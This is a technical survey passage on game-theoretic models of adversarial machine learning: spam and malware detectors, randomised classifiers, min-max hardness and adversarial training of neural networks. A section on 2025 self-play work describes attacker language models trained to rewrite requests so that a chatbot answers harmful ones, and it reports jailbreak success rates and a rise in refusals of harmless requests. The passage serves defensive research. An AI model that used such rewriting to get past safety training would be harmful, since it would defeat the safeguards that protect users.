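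A learner that meets many attackers could also learn about them over time. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) gives methods for a leader who knows what each type of follower wants, but not how common the types are. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) study a leader who knows neither. They measure regret, the total amount by which the leader falls short of the best fixed commitment over T rounds. They prove that no method can guarantee that the average regret per round goes to zero if the leader sees only the follower's action after each round. If the leader also learns the follower's type, their algorithm keeps total regret to roughly the square root of T, so halving the average takes about four times as many rounds. Spam filters are usually in the first, harder situation, since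 a provider sees the altered message but not the costs of the spammer who sent it.

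## Randomised classifiers and randomised attacks, from 2016

In the 2016 nested game, the learner picked a filter at random because it faced several types of attacker. Random choice can also help against a single attacker whose goals the learner knows. If that attacker can counter every fixed classifier exactly, the game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies (fixed choices), but it can still have one in mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over pure strategies.

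### Two detectors and two attacks

Suppose a company can run either of two malware detectors, and an attacker can disguise programs in either of two ways. The table gives the share of malicious programs that each detector catches.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 30% |
| Detector B | 40% | 80% |

If the learner runs detector A, the attacker uses attack 2. The learner then does better with B, the attacker switches to attack 1, and the learner goes back to A, so no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium. A learner who has to commit to one detector should pick B, which catches at least 40%.

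Now let the learner draw a detector for each program, choosing A with probability p. The share it catches is

0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p under attack 1

0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p under attack 2.

The attacker will use whichever attack is caught less often, so the learner sets p = 0.4 to catch each attack 60% of the time. The attacker can hold the learner to 60% by using each attack half the time. These two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The learner still catches 60% if the attacker knows that p = 0.4, as long as the attacker doesn't know which detector will judge the next program.

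John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In prediction games, the learner can choose from infinitely many weights and the adversary from infinitely many altered inputs, so further conditions are needed to guarantee an equilibrium.

### Random weights and random manipulations

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) added randomness to the simultaneous game of Brückner and colleagues. The learner chooses the parameters θ_L of a probability distribution and draws w from it, while the attacker chooses θ_A and draws x̂ from its own distribution. Each player minimises its cost from the original game, J_L or J_A, averaged over both draws.

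At least one equilibrium exists if the sets of allowed parameters are convex, closed and bounded, and each player's expected cost is continuous and quasi-convex in its own parameters. A cost is quasi-convex if its value between two points never exceeds the higher of its values at those points. This is weaker than the pure game's requirement of convex losses and strongly convex penalties, but it applies to the expected costs, which depend on the chosen distributions.

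For uniqueness, Rota Bulò and colleagues again use Rosen's condition. If the expected losses are convex and the expected penalties strongly convex, and all have continuous second derivatives, it is enough that

(ρ_L λ_L + κ_L)(ρ_A λ_A + κ_A) > τ.

λ_L and λ_A are the smallest curvatures of the expected penalties, and κ_L and κ_A are the smallest curvatures of the expected losses, each in the player's own parameters. τ measures how strongly one player's slopes depend on the other's parameters. Unlike the 2012 theorem, this condition does not require both losses to have the same second derivative. But τ includes interactions that the older assumption cancelled out, so the penalties may have to be stronger.

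The main example is a support vector machine in which both players use normal distributions, with a mean and a standard deviation for every weight or feature. An equilibrium exists, but the uniqueness result does not apply because the constant b in the score has no penalty. Rota Bulò and colleagues could have added one, but they argue that uniqueness would also require stronger penalties, which would restrict the learner or the simulated attacker and make the classifier less robust. That is a fair argument if the game is only a way to train a classifier, but the players could still aim for different equilibria.

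The expected hinge loss has no simple formula, so they treat 1 − y(w·x̂ + b) as normally distributed, which is reasonable when there are many features. With mean m and standard deviation s, the expected loss is then

s φ(m/s) + m Φ(m/s),

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left. The solver is extragradient descent, as in 2012. Rota Bulò and colleagues write that it converges whenever the existence conditions hold, but this is not enough. The convergence proof also needs Rosen's condition, at least with ≥ in place of >, which rules out several isolated equilibria. The earlier game with one spam message meets the existence conditions and has three.

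In this version of the game, neither player gains by randomising. Each player's cost is convex in that player's own choice, and the average of a convex cost over random choices is never lower than the cost of the average choice. When m = 0, the hinge loss is zero without randomness and about 0.4s with it. The penalties also grow with the standard deviations. At equilibrium, each player therefore uses the smallest ones allowed. Randomising helps in the game with two detectors because each program is either caught or missed, and no convex loss matches such a yes-or-no outcome.

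### Digits, spam and PDF malware

Rota Bulò and colleagues compared their classifier with an ordinary support vector machine, the 2012 Nash support vector machine and the 2007 support vector machine for invariances. They set each classifier's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 1% of legitimate items, and measured the share of malicious items it detected. The simulated attacker knew the classifier and made the most damaging change to each malicious item within a maximum distance. Each training set had 1,000 items, and the results are averages over five repetitions.

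On handwritten digits, the classifiers had to tell 1 from 3 and 6 from 7. All of them had detection rates of almost 100% before the attack. Under attack, the randomised game did about as well as the Nash version on 1 and 3. On 6 and 7, it did about as well as the version for invariances, which beat the Nash version.

The spam experiment used the TREC 2007 emails, with a record of which of 1,000 words each message contained. All four classifiers had similarly high detection rates at first. As the attacker changed more words, only the randomised game and the version for invariances held up better than the ordinary classifier.

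The malware test used 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless PDF files, each represented by which of 114 keywords it contained. The keywords mark embedded objects such as scripts. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since deleting an object might break the malicious code. The same two classifiers again detected significantly more malware than the others under attack, but slightly less when there was no attack.

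Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the gains on spam to more even weights, which force the attacker to change more features. The randomness itself probably contributed little, because the equilibrium variances were the lowest allowed, at 0.000001 for each weight and 0.001 for each altered feature. The attacker also knew the classifier, so the test did not measure the benefit of keeping the randomly drawn weights secret. The even weights may come partly from a cap on the mean weights, which the researchers tuned along with the other settings. They tuned every method on validation data under the same kind of attack as in the test, so the results do not show how the classifiers perform against an unexpected attack.

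### Thresholds on the attacker's reward

With n possible inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible classifiers. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, proved that in one class of games a learner who may use any of them needs only n + 1.

In their game, a share q of users are attackers, and the rest send inputs drawn from a distribution P_N that both players know. An attacker who sends input v earns a reward R(v) whether or not the learner detects the attack, and loses a fixed amount c_d if detected. The learner loses what the attacker gains, and also loses c_fa for each false alarm. Every equilibrium has the same payoffs as one in which the learner randomises only over threshold rules, which raise an alarm if R(v) is at least some threshold t.

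If the possible rewards are r₁ < r₂ < …, and honest users sometimes choose each of them, the equilibrium probabilities are

threshold at rᵢ: (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c_d

attack with reward rᵢ: ((1 − q)/q)(c_fa/c_d) P_N(rᵢ),

except at the ends of the range in use, where they adjust so that each set adds up to one. The first formula makes the risk of detection rise just fast enough to cancel the extra reward. By the second, the attacker imitates honest users, but only among the more rewarding inputs.

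For example, suppose one app in five is malicious, and apps generate ad clicks at three rates, worth 1, 2 or 3 to an attacker. The attacker loses 4 if detected, and the learner loses 2 for a false alarm.

| Reward | Share of honest apps | Share of malicious apps | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The attacker earns 1 on average at every rate (for example, 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1 at the highest). At the two higher rates, the learner is indifferent between raising an alarm and not, because the expected gain from catching attackers equals the expected loss from false alarms.

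Although the players' costs are not exact opposites, the game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game. The learner's equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees its equilibrium payoff whatever the attacker plays. The main restriction is the assumption that attackers keep their reward after detection. Dritsoula and colleagues say that this suits malicious apps and fake news, which earn money before anyone removes them, but not a spam filter that blocks a message before anyone reads it. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also finds that a mix of threshold classifiers is optimal and simple enough to make learning easier.

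### Games with and without a pure equilibrium

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Randomization matters* (2020) that a broad class of games has no pure equilibrium. In these games, the data come from two classes, each spread over the whole input space, and the learner classifies points by the sign of any continuous score. The attacker can move each point by at most a distance ε. It maximises the learner's error minus a small penalty, which depends on either how many points it moves or how far it moves them.

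If the attacker incurs a penalty for each point it moves, it moves only points that it can get across the boundary. After the attack, the strip on the positive side of the boundary contains only negative points, because the positive ones have moved across it. The learner's best response is to label that strip negative. This moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one.

They also proved that for any fixed classifier in this game, some mixture does better, at least if the attacker doesn't randomise. The learner picks at random between the original classifier and the best response to the attack on it, giving the original the larger probability. An attack on either one then works only part of the time.

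These results do not contradict the uniqueness theorem of 2012, which concerns smooth convex losses, not error counts. They also depend on the penalty. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that a pure equilibrium exists when the attacker faces only the distance limit and the learner may assign any label to any region of Euclidean space. For example, if the classes form two bell curves, the attacker can push every point towards the boundary without changing where the best boundary lies.

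When the learner can choose only from a restricted set of classifiers, there may again be no pure equilibrium. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) treated this case with a distance limit and no penalty in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. They assume that the loss is bounded, nonnegative and upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that it takes the higher value wherever it jumps. Errors of a neural network with a continuous score meet this condition if a score of zero counts as an error.

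If both players may randomise, the learner's lowest worst-case loss equals the highest loss that the attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier. So for any δ > 0 there is an approximate equilibrium in which the learner is within δ of its best result. An exact equilibrium exists if there are finitely many classifiers, or if the set of classifier parameters is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in them. A loss that counts errors is generally not lower semicontinuous. Meunier and colleagues also show that randomising the classifier does not help the learner when the loss and the set of classifiers are convex.

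In tests on small colour images from the CIFAR-10 collection, Pinot and colleagues compared a mixture of two networks with a single network trained on attacked images. Under one standard attack, the mixture classified 55% of images correctly and the single network 42%. Meunier and colleagues found a gain of just over one percentage point, and training two networks took about four times as long. The larger gain is in doubt because, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) report in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, later work showed that mixtures built by existing methods were more vulnerable than their creators had claimed.

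### Fixed classifiers that do as well as a mixture

Meunier and colleagues give an example to illustrate the value of randomising. Negative points, which make up half of the data, are at 0, positive points are at −1 and 1, and the attacker can move any point by 1. One classifier labels points below −½ positive, and another labels points above ½ positive. Under attack, each classifier gets every point wrong, while an even mixture of the two has an error rate of ¾. The mixture is therefore better than either of its members, but a fixed classifier that labels everything negative is better still, with an error rate of ½.

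*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with two classes and an attacker limited only by distance, some fixed classifier always does at least as well as a given mixture. Let h(x) be the probability that the mixture labels x positive, and consider the fixed classifiers that label x positive if h(x) exceeds a threshold t. The mixture's worst-case error is the average of their worst-case errors over all t between 0 and 1, so at least one of them does as well as the mixture. In the example, thresholds below ½ give an error of 1 and those above give ½, which average to ¾. A mixture therefore helps only when no such classifier is in the set that the learner can use.

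With three classes the argument fails. In one example, each class has one point, at a corner of a triangle, and the attacker can move any two of the points to a common place but not all three. A fixed classifier gives each shared place a single label, so it can protect only one of the points, and its error rate is at least ⅔. If the learner instead chooses at random between the two possible labels at each shared place, the error rate is ½. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) analysed such discrete cases in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* and concluded that randomising can be crucial when there are more than two classes.

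In the related problem of *strategic classification*, people change their data to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives conditions under which the best randomised classifier for this problem beats the best fixed one. Learning the randomised classifier takes about as much data as learning a fixed one when nobody changes their data. However, regulations may prevent the use of randomised classifiers in some fields.

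### Attackers who try again

An attacker who queries a randomised classifier many times can average the answers and learn the probabilities. That alone does not break the guarantee, because the theory assumes the attacker knows them. Pinot and colleagues therefore gave their simulated attacker the exact probabilities.

The guarantee concerns the expected loss per attempt, which is the right measure for spam, where each delivered message does a little harm. In the game with two detectors, the learner catches 60% of programs on average, even if the attacker sends a million different ones, provided that the learner makes a new secret draw for each. If the learner draws one detector and keeps it, the attacker can find out which one by testing, and the learner loses the advantage of randomising.

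The guarantee is also of little use when the attacker can resubmit a program and needs only one success. Suppose the four possible misses, one for each pairing of detector and disguise, are independent. An attacker who keeps sending both disguised versions until both detectors have judged each of them gets 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 91%, of its programs through. Against detector B alone, trying both disguises gets 68% through. The mixture is worse than B against unlimited attempts because the attacker can exploit the weaknesses of both detectors, although it is better against a single attempt, letting through 40% compared with 60% for B.

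The learner can limit retries by closing an account after a detection, the kind of penalty that Dritsoula and colleagues include. It can also fix the randomness in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a classifier that makes several random draws once and then always takes a majority vote among them. Sending the same file again no longer helps, but the learner loses some of the benefit of randomising. A vote over many draws would nearly always follow detector B, so a single attempt with attack 1 would again get 60% of programs through.

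## Deep networks and non-convex losses, from 2017

The Stackelberg program of 2011 and the uniqueness theorem of 2012 both depend on the linear score w·x̂. A neural network instead passes the data through several layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple non-linear function. As a result, the learner's objective function is generally not convex in w, nor the attacker's in x̂, even if the loss is a convex function of the score.

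### Where the convex theory breaks down

Even a network with two weights can have a non-convex loss. A network that multiplies its input by u and then by v predicts uv for x = 1. If the true value is 1, the squared error is (uv − 1)². This error is zero at u = v = 1 and at u = v = −1 but 1 at their midpoint, u = v = 0, so the loss is not convex. The slopes with respect to u and v are also zero at the midpoint, although a small move towards either solution lowers the error.

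The earlier proofs use convexity at several steps. The existence proof needs each player's best response to change continuously with the other player's choice. If a cost has several minima, the best response can jump from one to another, and the two players' response curves may then never cross. Rosen's uniqueness condition also fails, because it can hold only if each player's cost is convex in that player's own choice. The first-order condition that the extragradient solver is designed to satisfy no longer guarantees an equilibrium, since a network can meet it at a poor solution such as u = v = 0.

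The order of moves also starts to matter in zero-sum games. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example (w − x̂)², where the learner chooses w to minimise the loss, the attacker chooses x̂ to maximise it, and both numbers lie between 0 and 1. If the learner moves first, it picks w = ½, the attacker picks 0 or 1, and the loss is ¼. If the attacker moves first, the learner copies its number and the loss is 0. There is no Nash equilibrium, because whenever the two numbers match, the attacker wants to change its own, and whenever they differ, the learner does. If the loss were convex in w and concave in x̂, the order would make no difference.

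### Local Nash and local minimax points

Finding a global solution of a general game of this kind is NP-hard, so researchers look for points that small changes do not improve. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, point out that the right definition depends on the order of moves. Let f(w, x̂) be the learner's loss and the attacker's gain. A pair (w*, x̂*) is a local Nash equilibrium if

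f(w*, x̂) ≤ f(w*, x̂*) ≤ f(w, x̂*)

for every w near w* and every x̂ near x̂*. Each player considers small changes while the other stands still.

In a local minimax point, the learner expects a reply. The pair must satisfy

f(w*, x̂) ≤ f(w*, x̂*) ≤ max over x̂′ of f(w, x̂′)

for every w within a distance δ of w* and every x̂ within δ of x̂*, where x̂′ may be any point within h(δ) of x̂*. This has to hold for all sufficiently small δ, and h(δ) has to shrink to zero along with δ. Every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point.

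For the loss f = −w² + 5wx̂ − x̂², the point w = x̂ = 0 is local minimax but not a local Nash equilibrium. With x̂ fixed at zero, the loss is −w², so the learner can reduce it by moving w away from zero. But the attacker's best reply to w is x̂ = 2.5w, which makes the loss 5.25w², so a learner who expects that reply keeps w at zero.

Many training methods use gradient descent–ascent, which moves w down the slope of f and x̂ up the slope at the same time. In this example, with very small steps, the method settles at zero only if the attacker moves faster than the learner for the same slope. At equal speeds, the two numbers circle around zero. Jin and colleagues prove that as the attacker's relative speed grows without limit, the method's stable end points are exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases. Zrnic and colleagues likewise find that the faster side acts as the follower.

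Local minimax points do not always exist. A global solution for the leader exists if f is continuous and the sets of choices are closed and bounded, but the slopes of f need not be zero there. One example is f = 0.2wx̂ − cos x̂, with w between −1 and 1 and x̂ between −2π and 2π. At w = 0, the attacker has two equally good replies, π and −π, and the loss is 1. Moving w in either direction makes one of these replies more damaging, so w = 0 is the learner's best choice as leader. Yet at x̂ = π the slope of f in w is 0.2π, or about 0.63, so a solver that looks for zero slopes would miss this solution.

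### How hard local solutions are to find

Daskalakis and colleagues study an approximate version of the local Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain ε or more by moving at most δ. The game (w − x̂)² has such a point at w = x̂ = ½ whenever δ² is below ε, since the attacker can gain only δ² by moving. In general, they prove that such a point exists if δ is below √(2ε/L), where L is the maximum rate at which the gradient of f changes. If δ is large enough to cover the whole set of choices, such a point may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

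Even when a solution must exist, finding it is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. The best-known member is computing a Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove a limit that does not depend on any unproved assumption. An algorithm that can only query the value and slopes of f at chosen points needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of the number of dimensions, 1/ε, L and the steepest slope of f.

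Minimising a single non-convex function to the same standard takes a number of queries roughly proportional to L/ε. Every good step lowers the function, so the search cannot return to an earlier point. With two players, the learner's step lowers f and the attacker's step raises it, so the search can return to earlier points and cycle.

The proof of the 2020 result uses joint constraints, under which the attacker's permitted choices depend on the learner's. Most prediction games limit w and x̂ independently, so the result does not quite apply to them. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that, under joint constraints that differ between the two players, the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear function, which is linear in each player's choice.

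In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026), Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard with independent limits. Hardness proofs for other games often make one player imitate the other. That fails in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by coming closer, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead used the distance between the two players' numbers to encode the values in a logical circuit. If the numbers are far apart where they should be, they give a solution to one PPAD-hard problem, and if they are too close, they give a solution to another. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) then extended the exponential query bound to independent limits. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves CLS-hardness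 in two dimensions. CLS is a smaller class than PPAD, and finding a stationary point by gradient descent is complete for it.

These are worst-case results for general smooth functions, and they do not show that the losses of real networks are among the hard cases. The difficulty also arises only when the attacker's problem is non-concave. Bernasconi and colleagues note that if f is concave in x̂, a number of queries polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε is enough to find a suitable local solution, however irregular f is in w. A large enough modification cost can make f concave in x̂ for a smooth network, because the cost's curvature then outweighs that of the loss. Without this concavity, practical methods seek weaker solutions. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025), for example, looks only for stationary points of its non-convex Stackelberg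 model.

### Adversarial training with an approximate attack

The most common defence for networks is adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues put in its standard form in 2017. The learner solves

minimise over w: the average over i of max ℓ(w, x̂ᵢ, yᵢ), over all x̂ᵢ within a distance r of xᵢ.

This is the worst-case game of the 2000s with a network in place of the linear score. As Jin and colleagues point out, the learner moves first. In the same year, Aneesh Chivukula and Wei Liu also set up a sequential game for a network that classifies handwritten digits, in which the attacker uses a genetic algorithm to search for alterations.

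For a linear score, the attacker's best move has a formula or a dual program. For a network, the usual substitute is projected gradient ascent:

1. Start at or near the original image.
2. Take a small step in a direction that raises the loss.
3. If the image is now farther than r from the original, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat a fixed number of times, often ten.
5. Hold the altered image fixed and change w to lower the loss on it.

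Holding the image fixed in the last step is correct if the attack is the worst one and the game is zero-sum, because a small shift in the best attack then changes the loss only to second order. If the players have different objectives, the learner also needs to know how the attack changes with w, which requires implicit gradients.

Jin and colleagues analyse the case where the attack comes within ε of the worst loss in every round. A measure of the squared slope of the learner's worst-case loss then falls in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, down to a remainder proportional to ε that more training cannot remove. For a network, ε is normally unknown, because ten uphill steps may end at a local maximum.

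The dual programs in the convex models give an upper bound on the damage, so an imperfect solution makes the learner too cautious. An attack found by search gives only a lower bound, which can make the learner overconfident. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case on the CIFAR-10 images. At the end of training against a one-step attack, a network classified 94% of images correctly under that attack but only 1.5% under a ten-step attack.

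### Optimal accuracy and the attacker's loss

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, ask whether a best defence exists among networks of a given width and depth. They argue that in proofs of Nash equilibria the players choose from probability distributions or very general functions, while practitioners train one network of fixed structure. For such networks, they prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists with the learner as leader. This is because, if the weights have limited size, the worst-case loss changes continuously with them, and a continuous function reaches its minimum on a closed and bounded set.

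They also prove that if both players use the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, the equilibrium network has the highest accuracy under attack of all networks with the same structure. This loss is the network's highest output for a wrong class minus its output for the correct class, so it is positive when the network makes an error. A lower average loss does not guarantee higher accuracy, since losses of −10 and 1 on two inputs have a lower average than −1 and −1 but include an error. Optimal accuracy must therefore depend on more than the choice of loss.

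The equilibrium network is the one that adversarial training would find if it solved its problem exactly. Gao and colleagues argue that this explains why adversarial training works well. But their theorem shows only that the best network exists, and training in practice may stop at a worse one. They also find that adding the ordinary loss to the learner's objective gives a network that is no more robust, and no less accurate on unaltered inputs, than the one from adversarial training. With a finite training set, however, many neighbouring settings of the weights share the highest accuracy under attack, so it may be possible to improve accuracy on unaltered inputs without losing robustness.

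Robey and colleagues object to the loss that adversarial training normally uses. The learner wants to minimize the number of errors and the attacker wants to maximize it, so the underlying game is zero-sum. Because the error count changes in jumps, both players use a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This works for the learner because cross-entropy, when suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error count. But an attacker may raise that upper bound without causing any errors.

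Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can produce either of two outputs. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 0.11 and no other class has more than 0.10, so the answer is still correct, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. In the second, the correct class has 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51, so the answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first output, even though only the second is an error.

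Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong class's output exceeds the correct class's. The attacker finds the permitted change that maximises this margin for each wrong class, then uses the change that gives the largest margin overall. If that margin is positive, the attack causes an error; otherwise, no permitted change can. The learner still minimises cross-entropy on the altered inputs, so the players have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

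Robey and colleagues' argument applies only to three or more classes. With two, cross-entropy rises whenever the margin does, so an attacker maximizing either one chooses the same input. The argument therefore doesn't affect spam filters and malware detectors that only separate good from bad. Robey and colleagues also go too far when they write that the usual substitute removes all guarantees for the learner. If any permitted change to an input causes an error, the worst-case cross-entropy on that input is at least log 2, or about 0.69. A lower worst-case value therefore guarantees that the input is safe, provided that the learner has found the true maximum.

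In CIFAR-10 tests, standard training against a ten-step attack suffered from robust overfitting, a loss of accuracy under attack as training continues. Accuracy under the same kind of attack fell from 46.7% at the best point in training to 39.9% at the end. Training with the margin attack nearly eliminated this decline, with 45.7% at the best point and 45.4% at the end, but did not raise the best accuracy. It also required more computation, because with nine wrong classes each step of the attack takes about nine times as many gradient calculations.

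On nine leading models built by other researchers, the margin attack estimated accuracy under attack to within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that takes longer to run. An existing attack that also targets one class at a time did as well or slightly better on every model, so the tests support the choice of objective more than the new algorithm.

Gao's and Robey's attackers have the same objective, since the Carlini–Wagner loss is the largest of Robey's margins, but their learners have different objectives. Gao and colleagues keep the game zero-sum by training the learner on the margin too, which rewards it for becoming more confident in answers that are already correct. Robey and colleagues instead train the learner on a bound on the error count. Their algorithm holds the attack fixed when it updates the weights, which is not exact when the attacker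 and learner have different objectives. It therefore does not fully solve the Stackelberg game they describe.

### Self-play between language models

In 2025, researchers began to train chatbots together with their attackers. The learner, which their papers call the defender, is a language model that should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The attacker, also a language model, rewrites a request so that the learner misjudges it, and another model judges the result.

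In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, a single model plays both the attacker and the learner. The attacker receives harmful and harmless requests in equal numbers, and is rewarded when the learner gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. The learner's reward for these outcomes is the opposite of the attacker's, so this part of the game is zero-sum. In either role, the model can reason in private before it writes.

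Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the judge rates the learner's reply to every prompt as safe. In their idealised game, the learner receives a reward of −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one, including a refusal. If the learner gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, the attacker could always send that prompt and keep the learner's reward at −1. But the learner could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium.

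This proof assumes one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually draw their replies at random. For random replies, the argument shows only that the average reward on any prompt is at least 0. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so up to half of the replies could be unsafe on a prompt that the attacker never sends at equilibrium.

The training also includes rewards that are not zero-sum, for keeping to a format and for preserving the meaning of the original request. Liu and colleagues reinterpret these rewards as limits on the players' strategies and write that the theorem applies unchanged. But the proof relies on a learner who refuses everything, and one of the limits excludes that learner by forbidding refusals of harmless requests. The proof can be repaired if the limits allow some other learner who is safe on every prompt. Liu and colleagues state that they do not prove that training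 reaches an equilibrium.

The experiments covered five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the largest, disguised harmful requests from one public collection succeeded 74% of the time before training, 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play. On another collection, self-play was no better than fixed attacks. An attack that adapts over several conversational turns still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. The trained model is therefore far from the equilibrium in the theorem. Self-play did produce more varied attacks. When only the attacker learned, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play.

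*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses separate models for the attacker and the learner and rejects the zero-sum assumption. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would win by making the learner produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. The attacker's goal is instead to make the learner answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Each player's objective also includes a penalty for moving away from its original model, similar to the regulariser and the data-modification penalty in earlier games.

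Paulus and colleagues claim a unique Nash equilibrium for tabular policies, which set the probability of each reply to each prompt separately. The penalties make each player's problem strongly concave, so each has one solution. They treat the learner's problem as independent of the attacker, so they solve it first and then find the attacker's best response. However, their solution for the learner depends on the original request and whether it was harmful, while the deployed model receives only the rewritten prompt. If the same prompt could come from either a harmful or a harmless request, the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses it for each, so the learner's problem is no longer independent of the attacker. The claim also does not cover real networks, which use the same weights to produce replies to different prompts.

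The table gives the percentages that Paulus and colleagues measured on two models. The first four rows show how often attacks succeeded, and the last shows how often the model answered harmless requests that looked harmful.

| | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Self-play | Separate models | Llama3.1-8B: original | Self-play | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks (HarmBench) | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
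| Fixed attacks (DAN) | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Adaptive, readable text (PAIR) | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| Adaptive, unreadable text (GCG) | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |

Separate models protected much better against readable attacks but had little or no advantage against unreadable ones, which the training did not include. Both methods made Llama refuse more than a quarter of these harmless requests.

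Most of the improvement seems to come from the training method rather than the attacker's ability to adapt. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the Qwen attacker from learning to break the defence, the attack success rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench, although it rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on a second collection. The HarmBench rate rose to 14.1% when the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs, and to 19.9% when the training text came from the current models instead of a moving average of recent versions.

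## Tests on malware detectors, from 2018

Malware is harder to fit into a prediction game than spam. One wrong change may stop a program from running, while a clumsily disguised spam message may still sell something. Many malware detectors use yes-or-no features, such as whether a program calls a particular Windows function. Spam filters often use such features too, but a spammer can turn almost any list of words into a message, whereas many combinations of program features match no working program.

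A program change that switches one feature may also switch others, and Pierazzi and colleagues note that an attacker generally cannot calculate these side effects in advance. In preliminary experiments for *PAD* (2023), however, side effects did not notably weaken attacks on one set of Android features.

As in the spam models, the convex sets that the equilibrium theorems require are only an approximation, and they can include options that no real attacker has. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a program may have no working variant that evades the detector.

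### Min–max training on yes-or-no features

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues retrained networks once on 20, 100 or 250 altered programs. The results were mixed, and for some networks, using more altered programs made evasion easier again. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues instead computed new attacks at every training step, as adversarial training does for images.

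Each Windows program is represented by 22,761 ones and zeros, one for each Windows function in the data. The attacker may turn zeros into ones but not the reverse, because additions are assumed to leave the program working. The learner minimises its average loss on harmless programs as they are and on malicious programs in whichever permitted form gives the highest loss. Because the detector is a neural network, the attacker has to search for that form, and a program with k ones has 2^(22,761 − k) permitted variants.

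Al-Dujaili and colleagues compared four search methods. Two treat features as if they could take any value between 0 and 1, take 50 small steps to raise the loss, and then round the result, either at a fixed cut-off or at a random one for each feature. The other two switch on whole features where the loss rises most steeply; one switches on several per step and the other switches on one. A fifth attack came from later work by Grosse's group.

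The learner trained on 22,800 programs and was tested on 3,800 malicious and 3,800 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of harmless programs that each network flagged, followed by the percentage of malicious programs it missed without an attack and under each of the five attacks.

| Trained against | False alarms | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Several features | One feature | Grosse |
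|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8.2 | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 9.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Random rounding | 11.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
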